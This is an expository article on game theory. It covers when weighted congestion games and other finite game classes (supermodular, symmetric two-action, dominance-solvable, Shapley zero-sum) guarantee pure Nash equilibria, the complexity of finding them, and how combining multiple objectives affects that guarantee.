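Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, used the four-step test to find which other cost functions guarantee a potential. Under a mild boundedness condition, affine functions are the only ones that guarantee an exact potential in every weighted congestion game. Among continuous functions, a weighted potential is guaranteed in only one other case, when every resource has an exponential cost a × e^(φ × load) + b. Here φ must be the same for every resource, but a and b may differ.

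To see why exponential costs work, suppose each road costs each of its users 2^load. If the car joins the lorry, the load goes from 2 to 3 and 2^load goes from 4 to 8, a rise of 4, which is half the car's cost. If the lorry joins the car, 2^load goes from 2 to 8, a rise of 6, which is three quarters of the lorry's cost. These fractions depend only on the vehicle's size, whatever else is on the road. So when a vehicle switches roads, the sum of 2^load over all roads changes by a fixed fraction of the change in that vehicle's cost. If costs on another road tripled with each unit of load, the car's fraction there would be two thirds instead of one half, and no single factor would fit both roads.

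A particular game without a potential may still have a pure equilibrium. However, Harks and Klimm (2012) proved in *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* that if a set of continuous cost functions is neither all affine nor all exponential with a common φ, some three-player weighted congestion game with costs from that set has no pure equilibrium. For weighted congestion games with three or more players, a set of continuous cost functions therefore guarantees a pure equilibrium exactly when it guarantees a weighted potential.

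A standard US Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic, falls outside both families. The condition is looser for two players. Whatever their sizes, every game between them has a pure equilibrium if the non-constant cost functions are all scaled and shifted copies of one function that only rises or only falls.

Weighted congestion games without a pure equilibrium often still have a profile close to one. *Approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* shows that with quadratic costs, there is always a profile in which no player's cost is more than 4/3 of what they could get by switching alone. With concave costs, the factor is at most 3/2.

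Restricting the players' choices can also restore the guarantee. Harks and Klimm showed that a pure equilibrium always exists if every player picks one resource from the same list and each cost function only rises or only falls. They also found such games where a series of profitable switches leads back to where it started, so the potential argument does not cover them.

### How much can unequal sizes represent?

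Milchtaich proves that every finite game can be represented as a weighted network congestion game, using a construction much like the one for exact potential games. Each action profile gets its own link, and each action becomes a route through all the links whose profiles contain it. Additional links, each reserved for one player, connect the profile links.

With n players, Milchtaich chose the sizes n − 1, n, …, 2n − 2, so that any two players together weigh more than any one player alone. The load on a link therefore identifies a lone user. A cost function can then assign a separate cost to each lone user and use a fixed cost whenever several players share the link. Adjusting the separate costs is enough to reproduce any payoffs.

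The recipe turns Matching Pennies, with a constant added to keep costs nonnegative, into a game between a car of size 1 and a lorry of size 2 on four stretches of road. Stretches A and B cost 2 at loads 1 and 2, and 4 at load 3. Stretches C and D cost 0 at load 1, and 4 at loads 2 and 3. The table lists the car's cost first, then the lorry's.

| | Lorry takes A and D | Lorry takes B and C |
|---|---|---|
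| **Car takes A and C** | 4, 8 | 6, 6 |
| **Car takes B and D** | 6, 6 | 4, 8 |

Whenever the car's cost is not 4, the car can lower it to 4 by switching routes, and whenever it is 4, the lorry can lower its own cost by switching. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, even though the cost of each stretch never falls as traffic on it increases.

The shape of the network can still guarantee a pure equilibrium when players have different sizes. Milchtaich points out that this is true of any game that can be represented on the Wheatstone network, which consists of two parallel two-link routes joined by a bridge. For weighted networks in general, Dunkel and Schulz proved in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* that deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems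 for which no fast method is known.

Unequal player sizes weaken the potential argument much less when every player is tiny. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) studies a continuous population in which each person chooses one resource, such as electric-car drivers choosing charging stations. If people contribute unequally to congestion, the game generally has no exact potential. But when congestion depends on a single total, such as the energy demanded at a station, multiplying each driver's cost by their own contribution produces a weighted potential. With two or more independent totals, no such rescaling exists in general.

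A pure equilibrium still exists if costs vary continuously with the allocation of people and ties between resources are negligibly rare. The proof adds a small random shock to each person's costs, which makes the share of people choosing each resource respond smoothly to congestion. A fixed-point theorem similar to Brouwer's then gives an equilibrium of the noisy game, and letting the noise shrink to zero gives a pure equilibrium of the original game. This proof does not work for the car and the lorry, because the load on a road jumps when the lorry switches.

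### Finding the equilibrium

A potential guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists and that profitable switching will reach it, but not that it will do so quickly. With n players and two actions each, a game has 2ⁿ profiles, and a sequence of switches can visit all of them. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and all receive the position of their profile in this list, counting from zero:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

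Neighbouring profiles differ in one player's action, so the players can go through the whole list in seven profitable switches. Similar lists exist for any number of players, and with twenty players going through the list takes 1,048,575 switches. Here player 1 could go from 000 to 100 in one switch, but some congestion games have starting points from which every sequence of profitable switches to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

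Such long sequences require very large numbers in the payoffs. If all costs in a congestion game are whole numbers, every profitable switch lowers Rosenthal's sum by at least 1, so the number of switches is at most the sum's starting value minus its minimum. In the example with three drivers, the sum went from 96 to 60, so no sequence could have more than 36 switches.

Computer scientists describe the difficulty of the search using a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. In a PLS problem, each candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. A computer can quickly evaluate any candidate and find a better neighbour if there is one. Finding a pure equilibrium in a congestion game is a PLS problem in which the candidates are profiles, and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy.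 A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and nobody knows a fast method for any PLS-complete problem.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium in a network congestion game is PLS-complete. They also showed that the problem is easier when all players travel between the same two points and costs never fall with use, because a fast algorithm can then minimise Rosenthal's sum directly. The algorithm replaces each road with parallel links, one per possible user, with costs c(1), c(2) and so on, and finds the minimum-cost way to send all the players through.

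Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, in a network congestion game appears to be hard, even though allowing players to randomise can only add equilibria. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that the problem is complete for the class CLS, even if the cost of each road is proportional to its number of users. CLS consists of the problems that lie in both PLS and PPAD, where PPAD is the class that captures the difficulty of finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Completeness for CLS is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

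Anagnostides and colleagues proved the same for network coordination games, in which each pair of linked players receives a common payoff and each player's total is the sum over their links. Cai and Daskalakis had shown in 2011 that finding a pure equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete. The new proof starts from the problem of finding a point where a quadratic polynomial satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, which was already known to be CLS-complete. A coordination game's potential has no squared terms, because no player is linked to themselves, so they use two copies of each variable and replace each square with the product of the copies. They add further terms so that every equilibrium gives a solution to the original problem. Either some pair of control players randomises, which forces the copies to agree, or all the control players choose pure actions that encode a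 solution in another way.

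## Which other finite games always have a pure equilibrium?

Other structures besides a potential also guarantee a pure equilibrium. In most of these classes, players who keep switching to better strategies can still cycle forever if they start in the wrong place or move in the wrong order, so proving that an equilibrium exists requires another method.

### Games in which high actions encourage high actions

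When one shop raises its prices, its rivals often find it more profitable to raise theirs. When more people join a messaging service, joining becomes more attractive to everyone else. Economists call this strategic complementarity and model it with supermodular games, which Donald Topkis introduced in 1979. Xavier Vives showed how useful these games are in economics, and *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) extended the theory to bank runs, arms races and many other cases. According to *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024), every field of economics now uses them.

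In the simplest case, each player's actions run from low to high. The game is supermodular if, for every player i, any two actions a′ > a, and any two combinations b′ ≥ b of the others' actions,

u_i(a′, b′) − u_i(a, b′) ≥ u_i(a′, b) − u_i(a, b).

A player's gain from moving up from a to a′ must be at least as large when the other players choose higher actions. If an action has several components, such as a price and an advertising budget, raising one component must also make raising the other components more attractive.

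Suppose player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, each from 0, 1 and 2, with payoffs 2ab − a² and 4ab − 3b².

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 | 0, −12 |
| **a = 1** | −1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, −4 |
| **a = 2** | −4, 0 | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |

If both players start at the top, (2, 2), and move to best replies, player 2 switches to 1 for a payoff of 5 instead of 4, which moves play to (2, 1). Player 1 then switches to 1 for a payoff of 1 instead of 0, which moves play to (1, 1), where neither wants to change. If both start at the bottom, (0, 0), neither wants to move. The profiles (1, 1) and (0, 0) are the game's largest and smallest pure equilibria.

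The same procedure works in every finite supermodular game, because a player's highest best reply never falls when the others move up. Let x be a best reply to the others' actions b. No lower action does better than x against b, and x's advantage over lower actions never shrinks as the others move up, so some best reply to the new combination is at least as high as x. Suppose everyone starts at their highest action and then all players repeatedly move to their highest best replies at the same time. Nobody can move up in the first round, so everyone then faces opponents who are no higher than before, and the next replies are no higher either. Because the actions are finite, the process must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. This is the largest equilibrium, since each player's highest best reply stays at or above their action in any other equilibrium. Starting from the lowest actions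 and moving to the lowest best replies finds the smallest equilibrium in the same way. Topkis had reached the result through Alfred Tarski's theorem that any order-preserving map from a suitable ordered set to itself has a fixed point.

Milgrom and Roberts showed that the two runs also bound what sensible players can do. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff against every combination of the others' actions. Suppose x is a player's highest best reply when everyone else plays as high as possible, and z is higher than x. Then z gives a lower payoff than x against those opponents, and moving up from x to z changes the payoff even less favourably against lower ones, so x dominates z. In the example, player 2's action 1 dominates action 2, giving −3, 1 or 5 where action 2 gives −12, −4 or 4. Repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves only those between the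 smallest and largest equilibria. These bounds can be tight, but Milgrom and Roberts note that in some games they rule out nothing.

The example has no exact potential. If the players take turns switching between 0 and 1, starting with player 1 at a = b = 0, the moving player's payoff changes by −1, +1, −1 and +3 before play returns to the start. These changes add up to 2, but with an exact potential they would add up to 0. The example does have a weighted potential, 2ab − a² − 1.5b², with weight 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2.

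Some supermodular games have no potential of any kind. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each choose café 0 or café 1. Ann gets 1 if she matches Carl, Ben if he matches Ann, and Carl if he matches Ben, and otherwise each gets 0. All three choosing the same café is an equilibrium. But if only Ann starts at café 1, they can go through the following profiles, written in the order Ann, Ben, Carl:

100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 001 → 101 → 100.

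Each switch raises the payoff of the person who makes it from 0 to 1, and the sequence ends where it began. Ann could instead have joined Carl at café 0 on the first move, and the switching would have stopped there.

Whether a game is supermodular can depend on how we order the actions. When two firms choose quantities, a higher output by one usually makes extra output less attractive to the other. Vives observed that such a game becomes supermodular if we count a lower output as a higher action for one of the firms. This doesn't work with three firms, because at least two of them must have their outputs ordered the same way. The proof uses only comparisons between payoffs, so the condition need only hold after some transformation of the payoffs that preserves each player's ranking of outcomes. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a patent race that meets the condition only after we take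 logarithms of the payoffs.

### Conditions on the best replies alone

The descent from the top uses only the fact that best replies move up when the others do. *An extension of the existence theorem of a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium* (Sato and Kawasaki, 2009) therefore starts from that property. In a monotone game, as the paper defines it, each player's actions have an order, which we may reverse for some players. Whenever the others move up, a player must have, for every best reply to their old actions, a best reply to their new actions that is at least as high. Starting at the bottom and following best replies upwards then leads to an equilibrium.

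Takeshita and Kawasaki (2012), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for the Existence of a Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to games in which the property holds only after we reorder some actions and leave others out. One of their examples is this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 5, 4 | 4, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |

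We can drop row 3, because for each column either row 1 or row 2 is a best reply. If we then put the columns in the order 1, 3, 2, neither player's best reply moves down when the other player moves up. From row 1 and column 1, player 2 moves to column 3, then player 1 moves to row 2, then player 2 moves to column 2. Neither player gains by moving again, so row 2 and column 2 form a pure equilibrium.

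Takeshita and Kawasaki also proved a partial converse for two players. If a game has a pure equilibrium, then either the game has this kind of partial monotonicity or the equilibrium is isolated, meaning that it is not a best reply to any other profile. This converse is weaker than it might seem, because the definition allows one player to be reduced to a single action. The converse fails for three players.

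Takuya Iimura's discrete fixed-point theorem of 2003 replaces monotonicity with a substitute for continuity. It applies to a rule that sends every point of a grid to a point of the same grid, provided the rule never moves two corners of the same cell in opposite directions along the same axis. Averaging extends the rule to the space between the corners, and Brouwer's theorem then gives a point that doesn't move. The movements of the surrounding corners average to zero there, and since none of them oppose each other, they must all be zero, so those corners are fixed points too.

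The requirement is demanding when applied to best replies. If each player's best replies form an unbroken run of actions, a two-player game meets it when neighbouring actions of the opponent always have a best reply in common. Suppose two people pick numbers a and b from 0 to 3. Person 1 wins a dollar if a = b, and person 2 wins a dollar if b = 3 − a. No pure equilibrium exists, because both conditions hold only if each person picks 1.5. If each person instead wins for coming within one of their target, neighbouring numbers share a best reply and (1, 1) is an equilibrium. Even so, if the two take turns switching to a best reply, they can cycle through (0, 3), (3, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 0) without reaching an equilibrium.

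### Games played in turns

Every finite game of perfect information has a pure equilibrium. In such a game, players move one at a time and see every earlier move, as in chess. A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every position in which the player might have to choose. Listing all the plans and their results turns the game into a normal-form game, and the pure equilibrium is an equilibrium of that game. Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess is usually credited with the idea, and Harold Kuhn proved the general theorem in 1953.

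The proof works backwards from the end. At a last decision, the player picks the best available result, and we replace that decision with the result. The second-to-last decision then becomes a last one, so we repeat the step until we reach the start. The chosen moves make up one plan per player. No player can gain by changing only their own plan, because every move in it is already best given what follows.

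Suppose person 2 in Matching Pennies, who wants the coins to differ, sees person 1's coin before choosing. Person 2 then has four plans.

| | Always heads | Always tails | Copy | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Person 1 shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If we work backwards, person 2 does the opposite of whatever person 1 shows, so person 1 does equally well showing either side. Both cells in the last column are therefore equilibria. But the first two columns still contain the original game, so two people who adjust their plans one at a time could cycle for ever, with person 2 switching between "always heads" and "always tails". The guarantee depends on person 2 moving second and seeing the coin.

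### Deleting dominated actions

No player uses a strictly dominated action in equilibrium, so we can delete such actions and repeat this in the smaller game until none remain. If only one action per player survives, the game is dominance solvable, and the surviving profile is its only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

The surviving profile is an equilibrium because no player can gain by switching to a deleted action. When we deleted that action, another action still in the game gave the player a higher payoff against everything that remained, including the others' surviving actions. If we later deleted the second action too, a third gave a higher payoff still, and so on until we reach the player's surviving action, which therefore gives a higher payoff than the first deleted action.

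The game with payoffs 2ab − a² and 4ab − 3b² is not dominance solvable, because actions 0 and 1 survive iterated elimination for both players. It becomes dominance solvable if player 1's payoff is changed to 2ab − 3a². Player 2's action 2 is eliminated first. Player 1 then does best with 0 against either remaining action, so player 1's actions 1 and 2 are eliminated. Player 2's best reply to 0 is 0, which leaves (0, 0).

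Players who make profitable switches may never reach the profile that survives deletion. Suppose Matching Pennies had a third option that pays 2 to whoever takes it, whatever the other player does. This option dominates heads and tails, but two players who overlook it can keep switching profitably between heads and tails forever. If players always move to a best reply and each keeps getting a turn, they do reach the equilibrium. Once everyone has had a turn, nobody is playing an action deleted in the first round, and further turns rule out the actions deleted in later rounds.

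### Two actions and interchangeable players

A game is symmetric if all players have the same actions and the same payoff function, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose each action. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) showed that a symmetric game with two actions always has a pure equilibrium.

Call the actions A and B, and let g(k) be what a player gains by choosing B instead of A when k others choose B. Start with everyone on A and move players to B one at a time for as long as the next one gains. When this stops with k players on B, either nobody is left on A or g(k) is zero or less, so no one on A gains by switching. Each player on B has k − 1 others there, and g(k − 1) is positive because the last player to move gained by it, so no one on B gains by going back.

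For example, three people can each stay at home for a payoff of 0 or go to a bar with two seats. Going pays 1 if at most two people go and −1 if all three do. Then g(0) and g(1) are 1 and g(2) is −1, so in a pure equilibrium two people go and one stays at home, even though the players are identical.

Games in this class are potential games. The sum P(k) = g(0) + … + g(k − 1) changes by exactly the switching player's gain, so it is an exact potential. Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008), in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, use essentially this idea to turn any symmetric two-action game into one with a common payoff and the same pure equilibria. The argument also works with individual costs of choosing B, provided the players with the lowest costs move first. *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies* (2013) has a proof of this type for contests in which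 players with different costs of effort compete for prizes.

The guarantee can fail if players have more than two actions or aren't fully interchangeable. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric but has three actions and no pure equilibrium. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) gives a three-player example of the second failure. Another arises if Ann, Ben and Carl each want to avoid the person they previously wanted to copy. Rotating the three leaves the game unchanged, but with two cafés and three people, someone always ends up with the person they want to avoid and gains by switching.

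Iimura and Watanabe (2012), in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*, found a condition that also guarantees a pure equilibrium in symmetric games with more than two actions. The actions are whole numbers from 1 to m, and the payoffs must be integrally concave. This means that if we fill in the gaps between neighbouring profiles in the way that gives the highest values, the resulting surface is concave. Every two-action game meets the condition. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't, because the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against scissors are 1, −1 and 0, which dip in the middle.

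Iimura and Watanabe's proof raises all the players' actions together until one more step would make every player prefer to go back, and then changes one player's action at a time. This finds an equilibrium in which no two players' actions differ by more than 1, after at most 4(m + n − 1) payoff evaluations for n players. They also give examples showing that this class neither contains nor lies inside the supermodular games or the potential games.

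### Zero-sum games with no Matching Pennies inside

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses, so a single matrix of player 1's payoffs describes the game. A pure equilibrium is a saddle point of this matrix, an entry that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. Shapley proved in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that a matrix has a saddle point if every 2-by-2 submatrix has one.

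Let v be the game's value, the average payoff that player 1 can secure, and player 2 can hold player 1 to, by mixing. Let column j have the fewest entries above v, and suppose it has at least one, in row i. Row i must also have an entry of at most v, in some column j′, or player 1 could secure more than v by always playing row i. Column j′ has at least as many entries above v as column j, but none in row i, so in some other row i′ it has an entry above v where column j does not. Rows i and i′ and columns j and j′ then form a two-by-two game like Matching Pennies, with the entries above v on one diagonal and the rest on the other. The assumption rules out such a game, so column j has no entry above v. By the same reasoning, some row has no entry below v, and it meets column j at a saddle point.

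| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 1 | 6 |

All nine 2-by-2 submatrices of this matrix have a saddle point, and so does the matrix itself, at its top left entry. Shapley showed that such a matrix always has a row or column that another one weakly dominates, so we can delete dominated rows and columns one at a time. Player 2 drops column 3, player 1 drops row 3, player 2 drops column 2 and player 1 drops row 2, which leaves the top left entry.

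Shapley's condition also rules out endless switching. Suppose a loop of profitable switches existed, with consecutive moves by the same player merged into one. Player 1's payoff would alternately rise and fall around the loop. The lowest peak, the low points on either side of it and a fourth entry form a 2-by-2 submatrix. Because this submatrix has a saddle point, the fourth entry cannot exceed both low points, so it lies below every peak. Replacing the peak and its two low points with the fourth entry therefore gives a shorter loop. Repeating this leaves a loop of four switches, which is a Matching Pennies game, and Shapley's condition excludes those.

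The theorem doesn't extend to other two-player games. Shapley's paper contains a game that shows this, although he used it for another purpose. With numbers in place of his rankings, it is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, player 1's best response leads to a cell that pays (2, 1), and player 2's leads to one that pays (1, 2). No cell is a best response for both, so the game has no pure equilibrium, although every 2-by-2 subgame has one.

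*Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) shows that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium if and only if it is not a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, in which every action loses to some other action. If some action never loses, both players choosing it is an equilibrium. If every action loses to another, a player who is not winning can always gain by switching to an action that beats the opponent's.

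### How these classes overlap with exact potential games

The Prisoner's Dilemma has an exact potential and is also supermodular, dominance solvable and symmetric with two actions. But symmetric two-action games are the only class above in which every game has an exact potential. A zero-sum game has one only if each entry of its matrix is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column, a much stronger condition than Shapley's. Conversely, the bar with two seats has an exact potential but isn't dominance solvable. It also isn't supermodular under any ordering, because at least two of its three players must have their actions ranked in the same order.

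The last column of the table concerns players who switch one at a time, in any order, whenever they gain.

| Class | Condition | Argument | Does switching always reach an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact potential | One function changes by each switching player's gain | Take its maximum | Yes |
| Supermodular | Moving up is worth more when others are higher | Follow best replies from the top or bottom | No |
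| Monotone best replies | Best replies move up when others do | The same | No |
| Iimura's condition | Nearby profiles never push a player in opposite directions | Brouwer's theorem | No |
| Perfect information | Players move in turn and see all earlier moves | Work backwards from the end | No |
| Dominance solvable | Deletion leaves one action each | Nobody wants a deleted action | No, but best replies do if everyone keeps getting a turn |
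| Symmetric, two actions | Players are fully interchangeable | Move players across one at a time | Yes |
| Shapley's zero-sum games | Every 2-by-2 submatrix has a saddle point | Compare entries with the game's value | Yes |

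## Which changes to payoffs keep the guarantee?

Players with vector payoffs who maximise expected utility are playing the scalarised game, so they have a pure equilibrium whenever that game belongs to one of the classes described so far. Ropke and colleagues make this observation for quasiconvex utility functions, but that restriction matters only for players who apply their utility function to their average payoffs. In practice we often know something about each objective separately, for example that travel times form a congestion game and that travel costs do too. Whether the combined game has a pure equilibrium then depends on how scalarising changes the payoffs.

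A class of games is closed under an operation if applying the operation to games in the class always gives a game in the class. The two operations that matter most here are applying an increasing function to a player's payoffs and taking a weighted sum of several objectives, with the same weights for every player.

### Rescaling a single objective

Pure equilibria depend only on how each player ranks their own options given the other players' actions, so applying a strictly increasing function to the payoffs does not change which outcomes are equilibria. The function can differ between players and can vary with the other players' actions. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, gives the example of a firm choosing how much to sell to each customer. Its best choice stays the same if its profit is divided by the number of customers, which it does not control, but could change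 if its profit is divided by the quantity it is choosing.

An ordinal potential survives for the same reason, but an exact potential may not, because it must also match the size of each gain. For example, squaring suspect 1's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 4 and 9.

| | Suspect 2 stays quiet | Suspect 2 informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 stays quiet** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
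| **Suspect 1 informs** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

The number of informers is still an ordinal potential, but the game has no exact or weighted potential, as in the version where suspect 1 got 5 for informing on a quiet partner. The changes in the four-step test are +5, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to 4. Squaring both suspects' payoffs would restore the exact potential, because the game would again be symmetric with two actions each. The changes would then be +5, +1, −1 and −5, which add up to 0.

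Applying a weakly increasing function to players' payoffs may make two different payoffs equal. This can add pure equilibria but cannot remove any, because a player who does at least as well by keeping their strategy still does so afterwards. The three drivers choosing between the short road and the ring road have one pure equilibrium, with everyone on the short road. If they care only about whether the trip takes more than 35 minutes, they are indifferent between the roads, and every allocation is an equilibrium.

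Ties created by a weakly increasing change can still weaken an ordinal potential to a generalised one. Suppose the version of Matching Pennies that had only a generalised ordinal potential now pays person 1 two dollars instead of one for showing tails against heads. This game has an ordinal potential, with the same values 0, 1, 3 and 2 as before. Capping person 1's winnings at one dollar, a weakly increasing change, restores the earlier game, which has no ordinal potential. A generalised ordinal potential always survives such changes, because any switch that raises a person's payoff after the change must also have raised it before.

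Randomised play is more sensitive to such changes. For players who maximise expected utility, a concave increasing function of payoffs represents risk aversion, and a convex one represents a liking for risk. An action is rationalisable if a player can justify it by some belief about opponents who reason in the same way. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (2016) shows that concave functions can only enlarge the set of rationalisable actions and convex ones can only shrink it.

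Suppose an opponent has two actions, and a player can choose between payoffs of (9, 0), (0, 9) and (4, 4) against them. Tossing a coin between the first two options earns 4.5 on average against either action, so the third is never a best reply. Taking square roots changes the payoffs to (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2). The coin toss now earns only 1.5, and the third option is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. A strictly increasing function does not change dominance solvability if an action is eliminated only when another pure action beats it against everything the opponents can do.

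### Adding objectives that have exact potentials

Suppose each player receives one payoff per objective, with u_i^k for player i's payoff in objective k, and all players use the same weights w_1, …, w_d. Their scalarised payoffs are

u_i = w_1 u_i^1 + … + w_d u_i^d.

If objective k alone has the exact potential P^k, then a switch by player i changes u_i^k by ΔP^k. The scalarised payoff therefore changes by

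Δu_i = w_1 ΔP^1 + … + w_d ΔP^d = Δ(w_1 P^1 + … + w_d P^d).

If each objective has an exact potential, the weighted sum of these potentials is an exact potential for the scalarised game, which must therefore have a pure equilibrium. This derivation requires every player to use the same weights, because otherwise the players' payoff changes would match different sums of potentials. The weights need not be positive.

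For congestion games we can see the result in the resources themselves. If factor r costs each of its x users c_r^k(x) in objective k, a player's weighted cost is

Σ_k w_k Σ_r c_r^k(x_r) = Σ_r [Σ_k w_k c_r^k(x_r)], with r running over the factors the player uses.

The scalarised game is a congestion game on the same factors, and each factor's cost is the weighted sum of its costs in the separate objectives. If the objectives involve different factors, we can combine them into one set and let each strategy use every factor it used in any objective.

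Suppose the three drivers also care about money. The short road has a toll of €12 a day, split equally among its users, so each pays €12, €6 or €4 when one, two or three drivers use it. The ring road costs each driver €2 in fuel. If everyone counts a euro as two minutes, time and money together come to 34, 32 or 38 minutes for each user of the short road, and 36 minutes on the ring road.

| Cars on the short road | Potential for time | Potential for money | Time + 2 × money |
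|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 6 | 108 |
| 1 | 74 | 16 | 106 |
| 2 | 62 | 20 | 102 |
| 3 | 60 | 22 | 104 |

The drivers would all take the short road if they cared only about time, and the ring road if they cared only about money. When they care about both, two take the short road and one takes the ring road, a split that is not an equilibrium in either objective alone.

Shared weights can also be probabilities. If each driver's objectives are travel times on dry and icy days, and everyone agrees on the chance of ice, the weighted sum is the expected travel time. A congestion game with uncertain costs is therefore still a congestion game when players agree on the probabilities and minimise expected cost.

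When players differ in size, adding objectives can break the guarantee. If one objective has affine costs and another has exponential costs with a common growth rate, each alone guarantees a pure equilibrium. But the combined costs can include functions such as x + eˣ, which belong to neither family, so by Harks and Klimm's theorem some three-player game with these costs has no pure equilibrium.

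### Why an equilibrium in each objective is not enough

We can split Matching Pennies into two objectives that each have pure equilibria. Objective A gives person 1 their usual winnings and person 2 nothing. Objective B does the reverse. In the table, each pair lists a person's payoffs in A and B.

| | Person 2 shows heads | Person 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 shows heads** | (1, 0); (0, −1) | (−1, 0); (0, 1) |
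| **Person 1 shows tails** | (−1, 0); (0, 1) | (1, 0); (0, −1) |

In objective A, person 2 is indifferent, so both profiles in which the coins match are pure equilibria. In objective B, person 1 is indifferent, so both profiles in which the coins differ are pure equilibria. Adding the two objectives gives Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. Any other positive weights only rescale each person's winnings, so the resulting game has no pure equilibrium either.

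No profile in this example is an equilibrium in both objectives. If one were, it would also be an equilibrium of every weighted sum with nonnegative weights, because the inequalities that define an equilibrium can be multiplied by the weights and added.

Each objective has a generalised ordinal potential, which is the payoff function of the one player with something at stake. The sum of such potentials therefore need not be a potential for the game with summed payoffs. Splitting the game another way shows that the same can happen with weighted potentials.

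| | Objective C | Objective D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins match** | 3, 1 | −1, −3 | 2, −2 |
| **Coins differ** | −3, −1 | 1, 3 | −2, 2 |

In objective C both players want the coins to match, and in D both want them to differ. Each objective has a weighted potential, with weights 3 and 1 for the first and second player in C, and 1 and 3 in D. The sum of the two objectives is Matching Pennies for two dollars, which has no pure-strategy equilibrium. If each player has the same weight in every objective, that weight factors out of the sum, so the weighted potentials add.

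The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what squaring suspect 1's payoffs really cost. Suppose the suspects have also hidden some loot, which they will share equally. Each gets 4 from it if both stay quiet and 2 if only suspect 2 informs, but suspect 1 knows where all of it is, so each gets 0 if suspect 1 informs. The loot is a common-interest objective and has an exact potential. Adding it to the original game and to the squared version gives:

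| | Original game plus loot | Squared version plus loot |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay quiet | 6, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Only suspect 1 informs | 3, 0 | 9, 0 |
| Both inform | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only suspect 2 informs | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |

In the original game, the loot makes it an equilibrium for both suspects to stay quiet. In the squared version, if both are quiet, suspect 1 would inform for a payoff of 9 instead of 8. Suspect 2 would respond by informing, suspect 1 would then go quiet, and suspect 2 would too, which returns them to the start. Whoever switches gains exactly 1 each time, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

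A similar objective exists for every finite game without an exact potential. Such a game fails the four-step test, so the gains around some loop, followed in the right direction, add up to a positive number S. A shared payoff can change the individual gains but not their total, so we can choose one that makes each gain equal to S/4. We also subtract a large penalty from the shared payoff for each player who uses an action outside the loop. At any profile outside the loop, some player then gains by switching to an action in the loop, and at each profile in the loop, some player gains by moving to the next one. Exact potential games are therefore the only finite games that keep a pure equilibrium whatever common-interest objective we add.

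### Supermodular games and the single-crossing property

Adding objectives with nonnegative weights also preserves supermodularity, because the inequalities that define it still hold when we weight and add them. But each player's actions must have the same order in every objective. In the split version of Matching Pennies, objective A is supermodular if both players rank tails above heads, but objective B is supermodular only if we reverse the ranking for one of them.

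Applying an increasing function to payoffs can destroy supermodularity. If moving to a higher action raises a player's payoff from 0 to 4 when opponents play low actions and from 9 to 16 when they play high ones, the gain grows from 4 to 7 as opponents move up, as supermodularity requires. After we take square roots, the payoff rises from 0 to 2 against low actions and from 3 to 4 against high ones, so the gain now shrinks from 2 to 1 as opponents move up. The player still prefers the higher action in both cases, so their best replies are the same.

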